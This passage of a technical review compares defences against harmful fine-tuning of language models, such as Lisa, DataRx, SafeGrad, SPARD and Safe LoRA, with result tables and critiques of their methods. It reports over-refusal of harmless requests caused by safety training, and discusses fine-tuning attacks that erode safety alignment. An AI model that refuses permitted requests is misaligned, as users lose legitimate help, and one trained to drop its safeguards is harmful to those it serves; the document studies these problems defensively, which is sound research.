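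For a gradient of a given size, doubling $\rho$ halves the distance that the weights can move in one turn. The safety turn obeys the same rule, with $f$ in place of $h$. If the cycle eventually settles, the two movements must cancel out, which gives

$$\nabla f(w_1) + \nabla h(w_2) = 0$$

When $w_1$ and $w_2$ are close, this is nearly the condition for a minimum of $f + h$. The two losses then have equal influence even if one turn is nine times as long as the other. Huang and colleagues prove that the sum of the gradients shrinks to zero if $\rho$ exceeds a constant that describes how quickly the gradients can change. In practice, a turn of 100 steps may end well before it reaches its minimum.

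The reference point for the penalty moves at every switch, so the model's weights can still change a lot over many cycles. A fixed reference point is much more restrictive. Huang and colleagues also tested a form of EWC, an older method for preventing forgetting, that penalises distance from the original safety-trained weights throughout training. With this method, SST-2 accuracy averaged only 18.2%.

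By default, Lisa uses 100 safety steps, 900 user steps and $\rho = 1$. Each step takes about 8% longer than in plain fine-tuning.

### What Lisa costs in accuracy

With 5,000 user examples, Lisa lowered SST-2 accuracy from 95.3% to 94.8%, averaged over five harmful ratios. With clean data it lost 0.2 points and brought no safety benefit. The loss was larger for users with less data. These are the results with 10% harmful data:

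| User examples | Plain accuracy (%) | Lisa accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Plain harmful score | Lisa harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.1 | 91.3 | 3.8 | 44.7 | 34.8 |
| 2,000 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 2.0 | 51.0 | 34.9 |
| 3,000 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 1.4 | 51.4 | 35.4 |
| 4,000 | 95.5 | 94.6 | 0.9 | 52.0 | 37.1 |
| 5,000 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 40.2 |

The number of switches probably explains this. Training made 20 passes over the data in batches of five, which is about 4,000 steps for 1,000 examples and 20,000 for 5,000. With 1,000 steps per cycle, the smaller dataset allowed only about four cycles, and the penalty limits how far the weights move in each cycle. Longer training might recover the lost accuracy but weaken the protection, since Lisa's harmful score also rises down the table.

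GSM8K shows which part of Lisa causes the loss:

| Method | Llama-2-7B accuracy (%) | Llama-2-7B harmful score | OPT-2.7B accuracy (%) | OPT-2.7B harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 22.1 | 52.3 | 6.6 | 53.8 |
| Simple mixing | 21.5 | 48.9 | 7.1 | 49.2 |
| Alternation without the penalty | 23.0 | 48.0 | 7.4 | 48.0 |
| Lisa | 17.9 | 36.8 | 2.4 | 35.0 |

Alternation alone didn't reduce accuracy on either model. Adding the penalty lowered it by about five points on both and provided most of the protection. Lisa scored 4.2 points lower than plain fine-tuning on each model, a larger gap than chance would explain with 1,000 test questions. For OPT-2.7B, the loss was nearly two-thirds of the plain fine-tuning score. Only Mistral-7B, which had an unusually low plain fine-tuning score, did better with Lisa.

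In an experiment that varied the length of the turns, apparently using Llama-2-7B, the model scored 4.3% with no training steps on user data. From that baseline, plain fine-tuning gained 17.8 points and Lisa gained 13.6, or 76% as much. Lisa's default set-up also has a second reported score, 14.3%, which would reduce the share to 56%.

In the experiment on turn length, accuracy on GSM8K was, surprisingly, highest (18.7%) with 900 safety steps and only 100 user steps per cycle. If the total number of user steps stayed the same, shorter user turns meant more switches, so the reference point could move further overall. The harmful score was 35.5, about the same as with the default split. But this schedule takes ten training steps for every step on the user's data, so the provider would need more computation to get the higher accuracy.

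Huang and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty only on SST-2:

| $\rho$ | SST-2 accuracy (%) | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.4 | 49.0 |
| 0.01 | 95.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.1 | 96.3 | 47.4 |
| 0.5 | 95.9 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 95.1 | 40.9 |
| 5 | 94.6 | 37.1 |
| 10 | 94.5 | 36.3 |

The model's harmful score before any user training was about 34, so the strongest penalty prevented most of the damage while lowering accuracy by less than one point. This understates how much accuracy Lisa can lose. Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on SST-2 but by 5.1 on GSM8K with Llama-2-7B. A sweep on GSM8K would be far more useful to a provider choosing a value of $\rho$.

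### DataRx: choosing which examples to add

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tested mixing on newer models and seven user tasks, including arithmetic, medical questions, programming and translation. The user data contained no deliberately harmful examples, and the researchers added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They drew these from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks:

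| Model | Plain (%) | BeaverTails, random (%) | BeaverTails, DataRx (%) | Aegis, random (%) | Aegis, DataRx (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.2 | 59.2 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.1 | 50.1 | 12.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.8 | 88.3 | 62.4 | 37.8 | 30.0 |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than using no defence. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor examples in the collection. In one, the supposedly safe answer to a question about slipping an insect into someone's food isn't a refusal. The Lisa experiments also use BeaverTails for their safety data, which may be one reason the models there start with harmful scores as high as 34.

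A good safety example should also teach the model something new. To test this, the researchers divided harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered, and paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the prompts the model had answered gave lower attack success rates on all three models.

DataRx turns this into a score. It first computes the average hidden embedding of 100 refusals, $C_r^l$, and of 100 harmful answers, $C_c^l$, at each layer $l$. For any prompt and answer $d$ with embedding $h^l(d)$, the refusal score at that layer is

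$$s^l(d) = \cos\left(h^l(d), C_r^l\right) - \cos\left(h^l(d), C_c^l\right)$$

Let $R(d)$ be the average over all layers. For a candidate prompt $x_i$, the program compares the safe answer in the dataset with the answer that the model gives by itself:

$$\text{score}_i = R(x_i, y_i^{\text{safe}}) - R(x_i, y_i^{\text{model}})$$

DataRx scores safety examples and adds those with the highest scores. An example scores high when the dataset contains a clear refusal to a request that the model would have complied with.

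Part of the benefit comes from leaving out bad examples. A simpler method that keeps only refusals and balances their topics lowered Llama's rate with BeaverTails from 59.2% to 27.9%, while DataRx lowered it to 13.7%. With Aegis, the simpler method reached 6.0%, close to DataRx's 4.3%. Choosing the longest answers raised the rate above 50% with either collection.

Task accuracy hardly changed. With DataRx and BeaverTails, every model's average score over the seven tasks was within 0.3 points of plain fine-tuning. But for both Llama and Qwen, the paper's two results tables give identical accuracies for DataRx on six of the seven tasks, whichever collection supplied the examples. Separate training runs would almost never match to two decimal places so often, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other.

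The clearest sign of lost accuracy is on GSM8K with Mistral. Plain fine-tuning scored 54.4%, while DataRx scored 51.2% with safety examples from BeaverTails and 53.3% with examples from Aegis. All 14 combinations of selection method and collection scored below plain fine-tuning, by 2.2 points on average. However, they were all compared with the same plain fine-tuning run, so an unusually high score on that run would produce the same pattern.

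### Should safety data resemble the user's task?

Hsiung and colleagues found that safety training lasts longer when its examples are unlike the user's data. They measured similarity by the cosine between the model's hidden embeddings of the safety examples and of the user's data, then built safety-training sets from the most similar and the least similar examples. In 23 of 24 comparisons on Llama-2-7B, the model trained on the least similar examples had a lower harmful score after fine-tuning. With 5,000 safety-training examples and Alpaca as the user's data, the score was 39.7 for the least similar examples and 44.7 for the most similar. With SafeInstr added, the scores were 17.3 and 27.7.

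This result concerns safety data used before the customer's fine-tuning. For safety examples mixed in during fine-tuning, the DataRx experiments give some evidence that similarity to the user's data helps. One of the rival methods tested there, from Eiras and colleagues, rewrites safety examples in the format and style of the user's task. Compared with random mixing, it lowered attack success rates on all three models with both collections, for instance from 37.8% to 30.1% on Mistral with Aegis. The two results are compatible. Dissimilar examples used beforehand may create refusals that the task is less likely to overwrite, while similar examples used during fine-tuning may teach the model to refuse in the format it is learning. The rewriting may also have turned poor answers into clearer refusals, which would help regardless of similarity.

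### Refusals that task accuracy doesn't measure

Choosing prompts that a model fails to refuse can have a side effect. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) gave two Llama models 5,000 harmful prompts disguised as role play or hypothetical questions and sampled 64 answers to each prompt. They kept the prompts that produced both harmful and safe answers and ranked these prompts by the share of their answers that were harmful. They then trained each model on the hardest half, using its own safe answers as targets.

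They then measured how often the models refused harmless requests, both ordinary ones and lookalikes written in the style of an attack:

| Model and training | Attack success rate (%) | Lookalikes refused (%) | Ordinary requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Hardest prompts | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Hardest prompts and lookalikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
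| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Hardest prompts | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Hardest prompts and lookalikes | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |

Training on a random half of the safety prompts caused about as much over-refusal as training on the hardest half, while training on ordinary harmless prompts caused little. The over-refusal therefore came mainly from the safety data itself rather than from its difficulty.

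Gupta and colleagues did not train on a user task, and safety examples made up at least half of their training data, compared with about 1% in the DataRx experiments. The effect on over-refusal should be smaller in a fine-tuning service, but it is unlikely to disappear, because over-refusal generally rose as safety improved when Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data mixed into GSM8K.

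The choice of baseline also affects whether a defence appears to cause over-refusal. Vicuna answered 74.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, while LLaVA, which was fine-tuned from Vicuna on images and text, answered 91.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning can thus remove unnecessary refusals along with necessary ones. A defence that preserves both may seem to increase over-refusal when compared with plain fine-tuning, even if the model refuses no more safe prompts than it did originally. A provider should therefore compare the defended model with both the plain fine-tuned model and the original.

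When Gupta and colleagues added harmless lookalikes to the safety data, using as many lookalikes as hard prompts, refusals of ordinary requests fell by more than half on both models, but attack success rates rose by two to three percentage points. Both models still refused ordinary requests about three to four times as often as before training.

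## Limiting what the model can learn during fine-tuning

Lisa's reference point moves during training, but stricter defences keep the model close to its safety-trained starting point. The oldest approach restricts every weight. Newer ones restrict only some directions, some updates or the answers to harmful prompts, and are meant to leave more room for learning the user's task.

The papers that introduce these narrower limits usually report losing less than two points of task accuracy. But many of the tests used tasks the model could already do, or included no score from before fine-tuning. One method that lost little accuracy on film reviews lost more than 25 points on arithmetic with the same model.

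### Penalties on distance from the safe model

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the 2017 method against forgetting that Huang and colleagues compared with Lisa, adds a penalty to the user's loss:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the safety-trained model, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly its earlier behaviour depends on weight $i$. If all the $F_i$ are equal, the penalty depends only on the distance from $\theta^*$.

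EWC averaged 18% accuracy on SST-2 in the Lisa paper and about 86% in the Vaccine paper, both with Llama-2-7B. Plain fine-tuning reached 95% and 94% respectively, so EWC lowered accuracy by about 77 points in the first paper and 8 in the second. The 18% is barely above what the model reached with no SST-2 examples in its data, so EWC had prevented almost all learning in that case.

The Lisa experiments used five times as many user examples by default and about three times as many steps of safety training. More user data should have made the task easier to learn. The longer safety training may have made it harder, but plain fine-tuning still reached 95% from that starting point. A likelier cause is the strength of the penalty relative to the user's loss. Suppose that the user's loss for a single weight is a parabola with curvature $a$, and that $F_i = 1$. Setting the derivative of the total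 to zero shows that the weight moves only a fraction of the distance it would otherwise have moved:

$$\frac{a}{a+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = a/10$ the weight moves 91% of the way, and with $\lambda = 50a$ it moves 2%. EWC can therefore barely reduce task accuracy or prevent nearly all learning, so a single accuracy figure means little without a sweep of $\lambda$.

A distance penalty may also fail to protect the model. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on distance from the safe weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance stayed at about 0.9 while the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. Fine-tuning on 500 SST-2 examples without a penalty moved the weights by more than 2, so a limit tight enough to stop the harmful training might also stop the model from learning SST-2. With a penalty, however, the model might have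 learned SST-2 while moving less.

### Blocking chosen directions

If distance alone doesn't determine safety, direction might. The method in *AsFT* starts from the difference $D$ between a model's weights after and before its developer's safety training. It treats changes along this difference as safe and penalises the rest of the user's update $\Delta W$:

$$L_{\text{user}} + \lambda\,\|(I-P)\,\Delta W\|^2, \qquad P = D(D^\top D)^{-1}D^\top$$

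It needs no safety data, only the two sets of weights, which many developers of open models publish. The main tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 10% harmful data, with no stated number of seeds:

| Task | Plain accuracy (%) | AsFT accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Plain harmful score | AsFT harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.5 | 93.3 | 1.2 | 48.0 | 6.0 |
| AG News | 84.3 | 84.3 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
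| GSM8K | 23.8 | 26.0 | −2.2 | 56.0 | 14.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 49.8 | 58.9 | −9.1 | 20.4 | 3.2 |

On AG News, the defence lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for Qwen-2-7B and 1.7 for Gemma-2-9B, but raised it by 2.0 for Llama-3-8B. None of these tables gives a score from before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the models had to learn.

How narrow this limit is depends on the form of $D$. If $D$ is one long vector, the penalty is almost the same as a penalty on plain distance. *AsFT* reports a measured cosine of about 0.0006 between the safety direction and a harmful update, so less than a millionth of the update's squared length lies along the safety direction, and the penalty covers the rest. If $D$ is instead a square matrix of full rank, as the formula suggests, $P$ is the identity and the penalty disappears. The method's behaviour must therefore depend on how the code approximates $P$.

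An ablation in the same paper is consistent with the first reading. Penalising movement along the safety direction, instead of away from it, did not lower the harmful score at any strength. The paper presents this as evidence that the direction is special, but a penalty on any one direction among millions would have little effect. Comparing AsFT with a plain distance penalty, or with a version that replaces $D$ with a random vector, would show whether the direction matters.

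Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, block far fewer directions. They first run the safety-trained model on about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers and record the output of each layer. They then find the 32 directions $U$ that account for most of this output and remove them from whatever the adapter adds:

$$y = W'x + (I - UU^\top)\,BA\,x$$

These outputs have 4,096 dimensions in Llama-2-7B, so the adapter can still change the other 4,064. The fixed module makes training harder, so Li and colleagues also use a sample of the user's data to choose the starting values of $A$ and $B$. They adjust $W$ to $W'$ so that the model initially behaves as before.

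The table shows Llama-2-7B-Chat's average accuracy on eight commonsense tests. The paper tests the method only with harmless training data and does not report the number of seeds. PiSSA is a LoRA variant that also uses special starting values but has no safety module.

| LoRA rank | Plain LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) | SaLoRA (%) | Harmful scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 62.9 | 7.8, 5.8, 0.0 |
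| 32 | 60.5 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 5.8, 9.4, 1.4 |
| 64 | 62.8 | 65.9 | 65.7 | 8.5, 10.1, 0.7 |

SaLoRA's average score over eight tests is 1.8 to 3.7 points higher than plain LoRA's, but most of this gain comes from HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely ending to a short description. Plain LoRA scored 30% to 33% on HellaSwag, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and SaLoRA scored about 50%. Over the other seven tests, SaLoRA's average gain was 1.9 points at rank 16 and 0.7 at rank 64, but at rank 32 it scored 0.3 points lower than plain LoRA.

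The safety module reduces accuracy. When Li and colleagues replaced their starting values with LoRA's usual ones, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA. SaLoRA's own starting values make up for the loss, but a provider could presumably use similar ones, such as PiSSA's, without the safety module. PiSSA is therefore a more informative comparison than plain LoRA. SaLoRA scores 1.7 points higher than PiSSA at rank 16 but 0.2 points lower at rank 64.

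### Correcting updates that conflict with safety

SafeGrad leaves an update alone unless it would make the model less safe. At every step, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute a gradient $g_u$ on the user's data and a gradient $g_s$ on safety data. If the two point in opposing directions, so that their inner product is negative, they remove the conflicting part:

$$g_u' = g_u - \frac{g_u^\top g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s$$

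The result is at right angles to $g_s$, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss unchanged. The training program then adds $\rho g_s$ and updates the weights.

The safety loss is a KL penalty, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities on the safety data are from the original model's. Unlike EWC, it lets the weights move freely as long as the outputs on that data stay the same. It also needs few examples. With only ten, the harmful score was 4.6, compared with 31.5 with the ordinary loss for predicting a refusal.

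In tests on Gemma-3-4B, averaged over harmful ratios from 0.05 to 0.25, SafeGrad lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 93.7% on SST-2 and from 86.7% to 85.9% on AG News, but raised it from 60.0% to 66.2% on GSM8K. The harmful score fell to about 4 on all three tasks, from 49, 42 and 33 with plain fine-tuning. Giving safety much more weight ($\rho$ = 100 instead of 0.5) reduced the harmful score by another point and SST-2 accuracy by 1.1 points. Yi and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used.

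The gain on GSM8K is larger than chance would explain with 1,000 questions. Gemma may already have been able to solve many of these problems, and plain fine-tuning may have made it worse. A defence that keeps the model close to its original state would then appear to improve learning. Gemma's score before fine-tuning would show whether this happened.

Yi and colleagues didn't test the KL penalty without the projection, so it is unclear how much the projection contributes. The penalty alone may provide much of the protection. At a harmful ratio of 0.25, the cosine between the two gradients was −0.05, so the projection removed only 0.25% of the squared length of the user's gradient and might therefore hardly affect the task. The removed part could still matter for safety if it points the same way at every step while the rest of the gradient varies.

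Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, intervene only when the safety loss exceeds a threshold $\tau$. They first take an ordinary step on the user's data, which gives weights $\theta^+$. If the safety loss there is at most $\tau$, they keep the step. Otherwise they move back along the safety gradient $g_s$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^+ - \alpha g_s, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^+) - \tau}{\|g_s\|^2},\; \eta\right)$$

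The fraction is the shortest correction that would bring the loss back to $\tau$ if the loss were linear. The cap $\eta$, which equals the learning rate, prevents very large corrections. The method takes 8% longer than plain fine-tuning, while SafeGrad takes 54% longer.

Unlike most of the other papers, this one reports accuracy before fine-tuning, so we can calculate how much of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning is kept. The attack success rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini rates above 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The results in the table are averages over four kinds of harmful data, and the paper does not give the number of seeds.

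| Model and task | Before (%) | Plain (%) | SPARD (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Share of gain kept | Attack success rates (%): plain, SPARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 77.7 | 86.8 | 85.8 | 1.0 | 89% | 87.9, 9.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 62.3 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 1.0 | 90% | 91.4, 12.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, OpenBookQA | 77.6 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 0.5 | 93% | 40.3, 14.5 |

OpenBookQA consists of school science questions. SPARD also matched plain fine-tuning on SST-2 and on a set of short programming problems.

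Removing the cap lowered the attack success rate on Qwen from 9.5% to 5.0%, but it also lowered GSM8K accuracy to 81.9%, leaving less than half of the gain from fine-tuning. SPARD loses little accuracy partly because it allows some violations of its limit.

In the same experiments, SafeGrad also reduced Qwen's GSM8K accuracy by only 1.1 points. However, it reduced Llama's by 8.0 points, leaving a fifth of the gain from fine-tuning, and the attack success rate on Llama was still 71.8%.

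SPARD's safety results may be too favourable. SPARD selects varied safety examples that resemble the uploaded data, which includes the attacker's examples. Chen and colleagues drew the safe and harmful answers from the same training sets. In one of these sets, every prompt has both a safe and a harmful answer, so SPARD could select safe answers to the same prompts that the attacker used. With randomly selected safety examples, the attack success rate on Qwen was 15.9% instead of 9.5%, and accuracy was 0.7 points lower.

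GradShield moves the intervention from updates to data, filtering out training samples that threaten safety, where Antibody would only give them less weight.

### Constraining only the answer

A refusal is usually recognisable from its first few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues therefore proposed a fine-tuning loss that restricts changes to the probabilities of the first few tokens of each answer much more than changes to later ones.

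Lu and colleagues restrict even less. Their method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), acts on the last hidden state $h$, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next token. The score of each possible token $t$ is $h^\top w_t$, where $w_t$ is a fixed list of numbers for that token. Whatever happens in earlier layers, the model can't change its next token without changing $h$. SBR records this state for a few harmful prompts before fine-tuning, then penalises any change:

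$$L_{\text{user}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\text{safe}}(x_k)\|^2$$

The state comes from the end of the prompt, so the penalty directly controls only the first token of the answer. The default is eight prompts and $\lambda = 50$, and training takes 7% longer. A single prompt was enough to lower the harmful score on SST-2 from 67.8 to about 6. When the researchers applied it to earlier layers instead, the score stayed above 50, presumably because later layers could undo the penalty's effect.

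They compared both methods on Llama-3.1-8B with 10% harmful data:

| Task | Plain accuracy (%) | First-token limit (%) | SBR (%) | Harmful scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 67.8, 25.9, 5.8 |
| AG News | 91.0 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 69.7, 30.1, 5.1 |
| GSM8K | 82.8 | 88.0 | 82.6 | 71.1, 20.7, 5.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 33.6 | 45.8 | 74.2, 23.7, 6.2 |

SBR lowers scores by less than one point on the first three tasks and raises them by two on AlpacaEval, which has only 105 test questions. The researchers don't state how many seeds they used for the main results, though they repeated an experiment on the number of prompts three times. With other models on SST-2, SBR lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Gemma-1.1-7B, averaged over four harmful ratios.

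The first-token limit hurts classification more than arithmetic, the reverse of the usual pattern. Lu and colleagues point out that an SST-2 answer is a single token, so a limit on the first few tokens covers the whole answer. Most of an arithmetic solution comes after those tokens. SST-2 is therefore a reasonable test of this defence, though a weak test of most others.

GSM8K is a weak test here because the reference, 82.8% accuracy after plain fine-tuning, is a poor one. The model with the first-token limit scored 5.2 points higher, more than chance would explain, so plain fine-tuning left the model less accurate than it could have been. It may even have made the model less accurate than it was before fine-tuning. If so, SBR's loss of 0.2 points is little evidence of whether a user could teach the model something new.

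SBR might also cause over-refusal, which the researchers did not measure. They found that harmful prompts lie close together in the space of last hidden states, while harmless ones lie much further away, and concluded that the penalty would not affect harmless prompts. But their harmless prompts came from SST-2, and a harmless question that sounds dangerous probably lies much closer to the harmful ones.

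### A strict limit, tested on arithmetic

A safety loss that is low on average can hide a few serious failures. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore propose a limit on how many safety examples may get worse, called a chance constraint. Let $\Delta\ell_i$ be the increase in the model's loss on safety example $i$ since the start of fine-tuning. At most a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples may exceed a threshold $\tau$:

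$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{\Delta\ell_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so it has no useful gradient. The researchers replace it with a ramp that is never smaller, which gives a stricter condition:

$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\{1 + \beta(\Delta\ell_i - \tau),\, 0\} - \alpha \le 0$$

Each step takes the direction closest to the ordinary update among those that don't push $g$ above zero too quickly. This roughly doubles the time per step.

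Their settings make the limit much tighter than it sounds. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10$, the ramp simplifies to $\max\{10\,\Delta\ell_i, 0\}$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the condition then requires the average increase in loss, counting decreases as zero, to be at most 0.005. This again limits an average, and it allows almost no change in the safe answers.

With three seeds and half the data harmful, the results were:

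| Model | Task | Before (%) | Plain (%) | Chance constraint (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Harmful scores: plain, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | SST-2 | 94.0 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 1.6 | 54.6, 34.0 |
| | GSM8K | 17.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 | 36.6 | 63.7, 36.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | SST-2 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 2.3 | 67.0, 53.9 |
| | GSM8K | 25.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 | −2.5 | 68.1, 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SST-2 | 83.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 1.0 | 91.0, 77.6 |
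| | GSM8K | 17.5 | 35.5 | 26.8 | 8.7 | 89.4, 79.4 |

Llama is the best comparison between the tasks because plain fine-tuning improved accuracy on both by more than 16 points. The constrained model kept 94% of the gain on SST-2 and 52% on GSM8K, although the 8.7-point loss on GSM8K is within the margin of error, which is about 14 points with three seeds. The 36.6-point loss on Qwen-3.5-4B is well outside its margin. The constrained model's apparent gain on Qwen-3.5-9B means little, because plain fine-tuning reached only 30.0%, below the 38.0% the original model scored before any extra safety training.

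The extreme amount of harmful data doesn't fully explain the large loss on Qwen-3.5-4B, because GSM8K accuracy still fell from 66.5% to 39.5% when only 5% of the data was harmful.

A looser limit might preserve more accuracy. The researchers varied $\tau$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only on SST-2, where accuracy stayed between 92.0% and 93.5% for every setting they tried. We can't tell from these results which setting would let the model learn arithmetic.

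The method also preserves whatever safety the model had at the start, which was little in these experiments. The extra safety training raised Llama's harmful score from 55.3 to 78.6 before any user data was involved, so keeping Llama close to that model was unlikely to make it safe.

### Do narrower limits cost less?

The experiments by Entesari and Fazlyab include four of these methods under the same conditions. The table shows GSM8K results for Qwen-3.5-4B with 5% harmful data, a more realistic amount than half:

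| Method | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Share of gain kept | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.0 | | | 35.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.5 | | | 47.0 |
| SaLoRA | 68.3 | −1.8 | 104% | 46.9 |
| SafeGrad | 62.3 | 4.2 | 92% | 41.5 |
| Chance constraint | 39.5 | 27.0 | 45% | 38.6 |
| AsFT | 15.3 | 51.2 | −3% | 36.7 |

The defences that kept the model safer also let it learn less arithmetic. SaLoRA, which blocks the fewest directions, did not reduce accuracy, but it also gave no protection against harmful data, a use its developers had not tested. AsFT prevented most of the damage to safety, but the model learned no arithmetic. SafeGrad had the best balance. It prevented nearly half of the rise in the harmful score and lowered arithmetic accuracy by 4.2 points, which is less than the variation between its own runs.

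On SST-2, with the same model and harmful ratio, all four methods scored between 95.3% and 99.0%, and plain fine-tuning scored 98.5%. Scores on arithmetic spanned more than 50 points, which a provider who saw only the SST-2 results would have no reason to expect.

How strongly a defence limits updates seems to matter at least as much as how many updates it limits. The chance constraint and SPARD both act only on updates that threaten performance on the safety data, yet the chance constraint lowered GSM8K accuracy by 27 points and SPARD lowered it by one. SPARD caps its corrections, while the chance constraint has no cap and a much stricter threshold. The tasks also differed. Chen and colleagues trained on GSM8K with additional mathematics problems, and their models had only 9 or 10 points to gain. In the experiments in the table, the model trained on at most 950 arithmetic examples and had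 almost 50 points to gain.

SPARD and SBR have the best published combinations of accuracy and safety among these methods, but neither paper tested its method on a task where fine-tuning brought a gain that large. Running both on Qwen-3.5-4B with the same GSM8K data would show whether they still lose little accuracy when the model has a lot to learn.

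## Projecting a trained adapter towards safe directions: Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA edits the LoRA adapter after the user has finished fine-tuning. It needs no safety data or further training, only the weights of the model with and without safety training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues tested it in *Safe LoRA* (2024), mainly on adapters trained on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples. The method lowered the summary score by less than one point on two Llama models and by 3.5 points on a Gemma model.

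These small losses are hard to interpret because the method's algebra doesn't match its description. The exact version should leave most adapters unchanged, and the faster version, which produced the main results, both shrinks the update and changes its direction.

### How the projection works

For each weight matrix that has an adapter, Safe LoRA computes

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

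For Llama-2, the aligned weights come from Meta's chat model and the unaligned ones from its base model. $V$ therefore contains everything Meta's later training changed, including the ability to hold a conversation and to refuse requests. Hsu and colleagues got very similar results when they replaced the base model with a harmfully fine-tuned one.

Let $\Delta W = BA$ be the user's trained update. The exact projection is

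$$\hat{C}\,\Delta W, \qquad \hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

The projection keeps the part of the update that lies in the column space of $V$. The hypothesis is that updates pointing far outside this space damage safety.

Projecting every layer could remove too much of what the user taught the model, so Safe LoRA replaces $\Delta W$ with $\hat{C}\Delta W$ only where the two differ enough:

$$\cos(\Delta W, \hat{C}\Delta W) < \tau$$

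The cosine treats each matrix as one long vector. A "layer" here means a single adapted matrix. Hsu and colleagues adapted two attention matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 blocks, giving 64 layers.

Computing $\hat{C}$ takes about 2.2 seconds per layer. A faster version takes less than a hundredth of a second:

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}$$

Here $\|V\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. The paper's sample code uses this version.

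### The exact version should do nothing

Suppose that $V$ is square and has full rank, so that it has an inverse. Then

$$\hat{C} = V\,V^{-1}(V^\top)^{-1}V^\top = I$$

The projection returns every update unchanged, so the cosine similarity between the original and projected updates is 1. No layer falls below any threshold less than 1, and the defended model is identical to the undefended one. The formula in *AsFT* has the same problem.

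The adapted matrices in Llama-2-7B are all 4,096 by 4,096. The difference between two such matrices almost always has full rank, unless the training that produced the difference was restricted to a low rank.

Hsu and colleagues don't discuss rank, but they report results for the exact version. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers from a model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples at 4.66 out of 5 without a defence, 1.18 with the exact projection and 1.055 with the fast one, so the matrix they computed for the exact projection can't have been the identity. Rounding error may be the reason, since inverting $V^\top V$ is numerically unstable when some directions in $V$ are much weaker than others. Measuring how far the computed $\hat{C}$ is from the identity would show whether this happened.

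### The fast version shrinks the update

Write $u_i$ for the left singular vectors of $V$ (the output directions that safety training changed) and $\sigma_i$ for the size of the change in each. Then

$$C\,u_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\|V\|_F}\,u_i$$

A true projection multiplies each direction by either 1 or 0. The fast version multiplies each direction by a number that depends on the size of $V$. If $V$ has two directions with singular values of 3 and 1, the multipliers are 2.85 and 0.32. If $V$ is a hundred times smaller, they fall to 0.028 and 0.003.

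For an $n$ by $n$ matrix, the average multiplier is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\|V\|_F} = \frac{\|V\|_F}{n}$$

The average multiplier equals the root-mean-square entry of $V$, which is roughly how much safety training changed a typical weight, so a change of 0.001 gives an average multiplier of 0.001. Individual weights in these models are usually a few hundredths or smaller, so the average must be far below 1. The fast version therefore nearly deletes the user's update from the layers it projects, unless the update lies mostly in the strongest directions of $V$.

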